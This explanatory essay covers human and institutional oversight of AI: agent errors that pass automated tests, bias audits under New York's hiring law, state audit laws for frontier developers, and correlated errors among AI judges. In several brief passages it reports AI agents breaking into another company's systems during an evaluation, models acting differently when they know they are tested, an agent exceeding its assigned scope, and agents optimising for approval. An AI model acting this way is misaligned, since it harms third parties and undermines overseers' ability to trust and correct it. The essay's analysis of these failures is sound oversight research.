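A person who approves one command has one thing to judge, but an agent may take 50 steps to finish a job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 39% of its jobs will contain at least one mistake, and the person approving the result often cannot see where the mistake is.

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe such mistakes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the problem only by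 reviewing how the agent had worked, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the two cities farthest apart from west to east among the American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about 36 minutes to read at 200 words a minute.

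An expert can sometimes find a quicker way to check an agent's work. The laboratory's lead researcher on the project checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. He could see this at a glance, but he also described an error the plot would not reveal. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

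These cases show that a reviewer can approve a correct answer without learning whether the method was sound. They come from one laboratory and do not show how often agents make such mistakes. The laboratory's researchers had time, expertise and a known answer to compare with, which ordinary users usually lack.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that an agent's overseer is usually also its user, who wants the job finished. They cite research in which experienced developers saved effort by assuming that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also worry that if AI developers treat approvals as a sign of success during training, the approvals of tired users could teach an agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and offer no evidence that it has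 happened.

### Does reviewing wear away the skill to review?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away operators' daily practice but leaves them the rare, difficult cases, which need the most skill. If that applies to AI, a competent reviewer will become less competent over time.

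Their paper argues a position and reports no new data. Its evidence includes developers' accounts of finding oversight tedious and a study that recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less brain activity would be expected when a tool does part of the work, and the recordings cannot show whether someone has become a worse reviewer.

Stronger evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study measured detection by experienced doctors in real practice, but it was not randomised, so a change in patients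 or workload could account for some of the drop. It also measured how doctors performed without the tool, whereas a reviewer has to catch the tool's mistakes.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic, published in 2026, in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This is worrying for organisations that expect beginners to become reviewers. However, the experiment tested how well people learned a new skill, so it provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have.

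A study of airline pilots partly contradicts the slogan. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. The sample was too small to establish why, but the results suggested that pilots who actively followed what the automation was doing kept more of these mental skills. If so, the harm comes from passive oversight, and an attentive reviewer may lose much less skill.

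Research has established that unused skills fade. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that people lost more skill the longer they spent away from a task, and that they lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. But the review examined periods without any practice, whereas someone who reviews AI-written code still reads code.

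Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that reviewers are getting worse. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment does not show this either, because it took place within a single session and might disappear after a night's sleep.

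None of these studies followed reviewers of AI output for months to see whether they caught fewer of its mistakes over time. An employer could test this by randomly choosing some reviewers to keep doing part of the work without AI, and planting equally hard-to-spot errors in everyone's files at the start and a year later. If the reviewers who only approve the AI's work got worse at catching errors relative to the others, the most likely reason would be lost practice.

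## Do audits and laws for AI developers test the systems or the paperwork?

A recruiter who approves an AI system's choices one at a time is unlikely to notice that it favours men, because the pattern appears only across many decisions, which an outside audit can examine together. New York City's Local Law 144 has required such audits of hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law therefore has a record to examine, unlike most of the newer laws for companies that build the most powerful AI models.

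### What New York's bias audit measures

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool advanced. A group's **impact ratio** is its share divided by the highest group's share. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

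American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under another law.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit would not show it.

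Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, published in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, so most of these audits examined what a tool had done, not just the vendor's policies. But the rules let auditors pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Another 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are about equal for every group whatever the tool does, so those audits had almost no chance of finding bias.

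In 83% of the audits, auditors also didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all of these applicants had belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Both calculations are designed to find the lowest possible ratio, so they show how little the audits rule out rather than how many of the tools discriminate.

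According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access a tool's algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's code or training data.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process, and no regulator has to approve that description.

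For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers with no audit report posted might have used no such tool, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or broken the law. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which employers broke the law.

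This discretion probably also affects which results become public. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has good reason to decide that the law does not apply, or to risk the fine and keep the audit private. That may be why 96% of the ratios in the 2024 study were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, which is compatible with the 96% figure because each audit reports many ratios.

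### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers that tool, so few can complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

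The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff in effect back-checked the department by examining the same 32, and found at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6% of them. The true share is unknown because the department declined to investigate all 17 fully.

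The department's reviewers had not followed its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They had also picked the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not find any employer that hadn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to look for violations nobody had reported. Because it relies on a helpline that lost three quarters of test calls, the department will see little evidence of non-compliance even if violations are widespread.

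It has since become better equipped. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a more aggressive commissioner announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026. They could recalculate the figures in published audits, but some faults can be found without their expertise. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group selected most often. In 86%, they could not find the legally required date when the employer began using the tool, so even the paperwork was often incomplete.

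### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

**Frontier developers**, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have so far done much of their own checking. Many publish a **safety framework**, which describes the dangerous capabilities they will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. The company chooses the thresholds, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. California and New York now require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

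A company can also rewrite a framework it wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

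Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument, since one company's pause might achieve little. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when the new policy no longer promises a pause. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its framework could have found full compliance before and after the change.

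### Five arrangements for outside examination

Governments and developers have created or promised several kinds of outside examination, which differ in who controls the examiner and what the examiner can do.

| | Who picks and pays the examiner? | What access does it have? | What does it examine? | What can it publish? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | Documents, the model or both | Findings, within confidentiality rules | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
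| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The state can sue for a penalty |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the developer agrees to | Risks or internal controls | No duty to publish results | No automatic consequence |
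| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to | Reports go to a committee of the board | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The company agrees to host them | Access from inside the company, on agreed terms | Potentially both the models and the company's conduct | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require the Commission to test models on any schedule.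 The Commission could lawfully rely mostly on documents, much as Britain's Parliament can reject statutory instruments but almost never does.

### What an Illinois auditor will have to find out

Illinois is the first American state to require annual audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed it at the end of November among the laws due to start in January.

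The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers will find it much harder than New York employers do to argue that they aren't covered. The engrossed bill, an official text from before final passage, also requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and assesses the developer's internal controls. The section requires developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, respond to test results and use outside evaluators, and then to follow that description. It does not limit how dangerous a capability may be or specify how many tests to run. A developer that promises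 ten tests and runs nine may therefore have a deviation to explain, while one that promises two and runs both complies, even though the first probably knows more about its model.

If a developer weakens its framework, the bill requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor checks the developer's conduct against the weaker version.

The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The bill does not specify whether the "materials" include the model itself. An auditor could argue that assessing a safeguard requires trying to get past it, or could read only the developer's test reports. Cooley expects the audits to involve verifying that safeguards work, which the text permits but does not clearly require.

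The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, which puts pressure on the current one. The Gujarat experiment removed this pressure by assigning auditors at random.

A bad report can lead to a penalty only if the state's attorney general sues over the violation, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Every developer subject to the audits earns more than $500 million a year, so the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The publicity might hurt the developer more, although it may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security and public safety.

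The bill's protection for whistleblowers may be at least as useful as the audit, because an employee may know about a worrying test that is missing from the documents the auditor reads. The bill bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the state about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company.

### California regulates the examiners

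California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, sets standards for the people who examine AI systems. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and the procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest. The examined company may pay the organisation at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, as CIO Dive reported.

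Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said that it sent "a clear message that California is taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). That overstates the law, which will lead to a model being assessed only if a developer asks. But the law could improve audits in Illinois, where developers will need auditors from 2028, because a designation that California can withdraw would help the public tell which auditors are competent.

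Developers may also want an assessment as a legal defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." That wording should discourage judges from deferring to audits the way many deferred to employers' anti-discrimination policies.

### Pledges to let outsiders in

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to a White House accord. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. The accord calls for internal oversight teams, independent external audits and a board committee to oversee the reports. A board could learn a lot about problems from such audits if it wanted to, but it could also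 choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise.

The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can watch a test as it runs, which is an advantage over an auditor who visits once a year to read a report on it. However, Boeing's authorised representatives were insiders too, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second simulator test. Embedded evaluators will be more useful if they can take a finding to a regulator or the public without asking the company first.

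Congress may still replace these arrangements. CBS News reports that the governor of Illinois has asked the incoming Democratic majority for federal rules that build on state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also wants federal legislation, arguing that conflicting state laws would be costly and hurt startups. That concern is somewhat reasonable for the many state laws on chatbots, but much less so for the Illinois audit, which exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less. Congress has already considered a moratorium clause that would have blocked state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in 2025.

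### Tests that changed something

Some of the testing in 2026 was more than paperwork. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its current tasks were not suited to models that capable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just reached that level. An evaluator that was only filling in a form could have published a precise figure and left out the warning. But METR still had no reliable figure for the models people most needed to know about.

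Tests have also stopped releases. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If the stated reasons are right, these tests found a fault and somebody acted on it, as substantive oversight requires. These cases do not show how often tests catch faults, because nobody announces the faults that a test missed. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

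Sometimes the tests themselves went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and no audit was involved.

METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, then examined the incident, and both published reports in August. METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. Studying that evidence is much closer to testing a system than reading a company's policy on incidents.

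The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services free of charge and analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The free services did not necessarily influence the findings, but another developer could refuse to provide them. A related model might also overlook the same things as the agents it examined. An outside examiner would be in a stronger position with its own budget and a legal right to the records.

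### Self-assessment and audit washing

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and can test them months before anyone else has access. Each outsider they let in might leak a trade secret or a dangerous capability. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay when he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. If companies already hold back unsafe models, outside control adds less. But Amodei and Altman offered to host evaluators, which suggests they don't think the public should simply trust a developer's own tests.

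Critics reply that a developer that gains from a release should not be the only judge of its safety. Adding an auditor may not satisfy them, because they also worry about **audit washing**, the use of a weak audit to make a product look safer or fairer than the evidence shows.

Gerchick and colleagues found claims of this kind in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases," although the published version seemed to omit the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the data lacked the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data for others to check.

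Weak audits can still be useful if they are public. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and impossible ratios only because the law required employers to post their results. If the audits had gone only to a board committee, as under the White House accord, outsiders would have had nothing to examine.

Publication also gives companies a reason to prefer a mild audit. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their existing bias audits, so that they can fix any gaps before the city finds them. Such a review may well be more thorough and do more good than the official audit, since people can be franker when nobody will use their words against them, but the public would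 not see it.

Readers can misunderstand even an honest audit. When Local Law 144 took effect, one news outlet told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist," which the law has never required. The public could easily misread the Illinois audits in the same way, by taking "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe. The engrossed bill requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so readers should be able to tell from the report whether the auditor tested the model or only read about it, unless the developer has redacted that part.

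## Who can oversee institutions run by AI agents?

An annual audit, like the one Illinois will require of AI developers, is useful only if the auditor can review a year's work. That will get harder as organisations hand work to **AI agents**, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An **agent-run institution** is an organisation or public function in which AI agents do most of the work and may do part of the checking.

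### What exists in 2026

So far, companies and public bodies have mostly delegated streams of work to agents, while people still run the organisations. At a software company studied by He and colleagues, for example, automated tools came to review more code changes than people did. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact." The inventory counts AI of every kind, so it does not show how much work agents do.

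*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a very small business run by AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it chose stock, set prices and tried to make a profit. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. For a second trial, Anthropic used better models and tools and added another agent as "CEO." The shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The CEO did not prevent the giveaway, and because Anthropic changed several things at once, it is unclear from the trial whether the CEO helped.

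Larger agent-run institutions with their own constitutions and courts are still proposals.

### What agents change for an overseer

Agents can produce more work than people can read. Suppose an agency used agents to settle a million benefit claims a year, and each claim left a log as long as the 7,230-word one Passi and Singh described. Reading every log would take more than 330 people working full time, which would cancel much of the saving from using agents.

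The overseer also depends on records that the agents write. An agent that misreads a medical report will probably log the misreading as fact, and an overseer who sees only the log will find nothing wrong. Boeing's description of MCAS misled the FAA in a similar way, but people at Boeing knew more than they had told the agency, and investigators later found their emails. When an agent makes an honest mistake, there may be nobody who knows the truth. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistake.

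Overseers also tend to check agents at the wrong times. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which drew on interviews with civil servants, found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, which treats an AI system as a product whose risks stay fairly stable after release. They add that responsibility for an agent is often spread across several companies. If one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third gives it access to customers' accounts, nobody may know what the agent will do, even if each company discloses everything it knows.

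### The argument that procedure was always a substitute

Caputo is more hopeful. He argues that American administrative law came to rely on procedure because judges and legislators could not evaluate the substance of technical decisions. In 1887 Congress created a commission to regulate railways, but judges had no good way to tell whether a freight rate was reasonable. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on checking whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. Later reforms added more records, reasons and hearings. The government recently took three years to revise one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, and in the process it received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

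If overseers relied on procedure because expert attention was scarce, they might need less procedure once that attention is plentiful. An AI auditor could in theory examine every decision instead of a sample, compare similar cases, and pass unusual ones to people. Congressional staff could ask an AI system which assumptions most affected an agency's cost estimate. Correcting an AI system can also improve every later case, whereas thousands of other officials carry on as before when a court overturns one official's decision.

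Caputo also hopes overseers will be able to examine an AI system's reasoning directly. An official who denies a disability claim may not know the real reasons for the decision, let alone record them. Researchers in **interpretability** study what happens inside a model and might one day tell whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

His strongest point is probably that the alternative to AI review is often no review. Agencies make millions of decisions each year, and no one reviews most of them.

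### What the argument depends on

Caputo writes that his proposal can work only if the effort oversight takes grows more slowly than the complexity of the work overseen. He expects this because checking an answer generally takes less effort than producing it, and because an audit method can be reused across many cases. If he is wrong, he says, the proposal fails and adds another layer of paperwork.

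Moving from procedure to substance also requires progress in research on interpretability, alignment (making a system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue) and scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise AI). Caputo calls the technology nascent. Even if it matures, he would keep the procedures that let the public take part in decisions.

Suppose 5% of the agency's million decisions are faulty. People who read a random 1% of them and catch 60% of the faults in that sample will find 300. An AI auditor that reads everything and catches only 30% will find 15,000, which is a strong argument for using it. But if it also wrongly flags 4% of the sound decisions, it will raise 38,000 false alarms. Settling all 53,000 flags at half an hour each would keep about 15 people busy all year. Even if reading becomes almost free, the work of settling flags will double when the number of decisions doubles,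 unless the auditor improves.

Caputo acknowledges that his more immediate reforms are "mostly procedural in character." Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Such an audit could be substantive if the standards required measuring the system's error rate. But if judges only confirmed that an audit took place, they would repeat what many courts did when they confirmed only that employers had anti-discrimination policies.

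### What reaches the person who signs

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes how the same tools could weaken oversight. Niu argues that authority usually erodes through small changes in what information reaches the decision-maker, how the options are prepared, and which signals count as good performance. The decision-maker keeps the right to sign, but the real choices are made before that point.

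His examples come from imperial China, where emperors could not read everything sent to them. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted orders to reach their generals faster than the civil service could deliver them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which had to wait. A later official history recorded that their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's. They could sometimes exercise this power by delaying a document rather than falsifying it.

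Niu thinks that software which retrieves documents, ranks them and drafts recommendations now occupies the messengers' position. Once approving a polished draft takes less effort than going back to the file, busy officials will mostly approve. That would be a form of decoupling, since the official procedure would still describe a person making the decision.

This closely fits Caputo's plan. At the agency with a million decisions, staff see only the 53,000 that the auditor flags, and the other 947,000 contain 35,000 faults. Even if the staff judge every flagged case well and have full authority over the rest, the auditor has in effect decided which cases they can correct. House leaders had similar power over members who relied on their summaries.

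Niu offers less evidence on how often this happens. He chose the historical cases to illustrate the mechanism. He also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. The comparison cannot show whether these governments absorb failures before the public hears of them or have fewer failures to begin with, and Niu presents it only as a test of whether his theory is plausible.

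### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

One way to catch faults that an auditor misses is to add a second auditor. Suppose each misses 30% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get through (0.3 × 0.3). More will get through if the two auditors tend to miss the same faults.

Let *m* be the share of faults that each checker misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is:

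*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the share that both would miss by chance. The largest possible addition to it is *m*(1 − *m*), which brings the total up to *m*, and *r* is the fraction of that addition which actually occurs. With *m* at 30%:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
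| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, more than twice as many faults get through as a manager who assumed independence would expect. A less accurate second checker, one that missed half of all faults, would be a better choice if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, because only 15% of faults would then get past both.

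Making checkers independent also increases the share of sound cases they wrongly stop. If each of two checkers wrongly stops 4% of sound cases, and either one can stop a case, together they stop 7.8% when their false alarms are independent, but only 5.5% when their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations in language models acting as judges. The models chose the better of two answers and were counted as right when they matched a reference choice. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on 400 pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. The second result is close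 to the 0.6 row of the table. Two judges who are each wrong 29% of the time would both be wrong on about 8% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, but at this correlation they are both wrong on about 21%.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. On the 400 pairs, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. Small models might help more in a check where any single model can flag a case for a person to review.

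In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a different task, deciding how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

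Kohli summarises this as an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, it is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation, *r*, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

Models' errors seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared 130 models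 with others of similar ability from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

The leading models can still be worth having because they make far fewer errors, even though they have more of them in common. On Hossain and colleagues' 400 pairs, the small models were right 66% of the time when shown both answers together, with an error correlation of 0.20. By the formula above, two small models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the three leading models.

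These figures may not carry over to oversight, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding a fault in a benefit decision. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Judges who all gave the right answer would then be counted as all wrong, which matters more when the judges make few errors of their own. People share blind spots too, as the journal reviewers in the BMJ's experiments probably did. In Kohli's data, the effective number was higher for people than for the models, at between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one that most of 100 people gave.

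Switching to another kind of software doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models," a different sort of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. It could not establish why, but both kinds of judge might share tendencies from training, or the people who set the reference marks might have followed unwritten conventions.

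### Constitutions, courts and registries for agents

Some researchers want to govern agents with institutions modelled on human ones. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that in most systems the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Ruan proposes dividing these powers among three branches. One would write the rules for a task, another would carry out the task, and a third would verify the result before release. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO," a body that makes decisions through software on a blockchain.

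Separating the worker from the checker is sensible, and it might stop an agent from approving its own work to earn a reward. It will do less against honest mistakes if agents built on one model fill all three branches, since a checker that interprets the evidence exactly as the worker did will rarely disagree with it. Ruan also wants tamper-proof logs, which could prove that nobody altered a record but not that the record was correct when it was made.

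Ruan describes how the system would handle an international financial settlement. The example shows how the parts would fit together, but not how many faults the third branch would catch. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author works for a foundation that promotes the system and its digital token.

A second paper, *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), examines agents that already exist. OpenClaw is software that individuals use to run their own agents. More than 770,000 agents have registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though only about 12% were active during the period studied. Ruan listed 64 functions that he thinks a society needs, such as courts and enforcement, and found at most 19% of them present.

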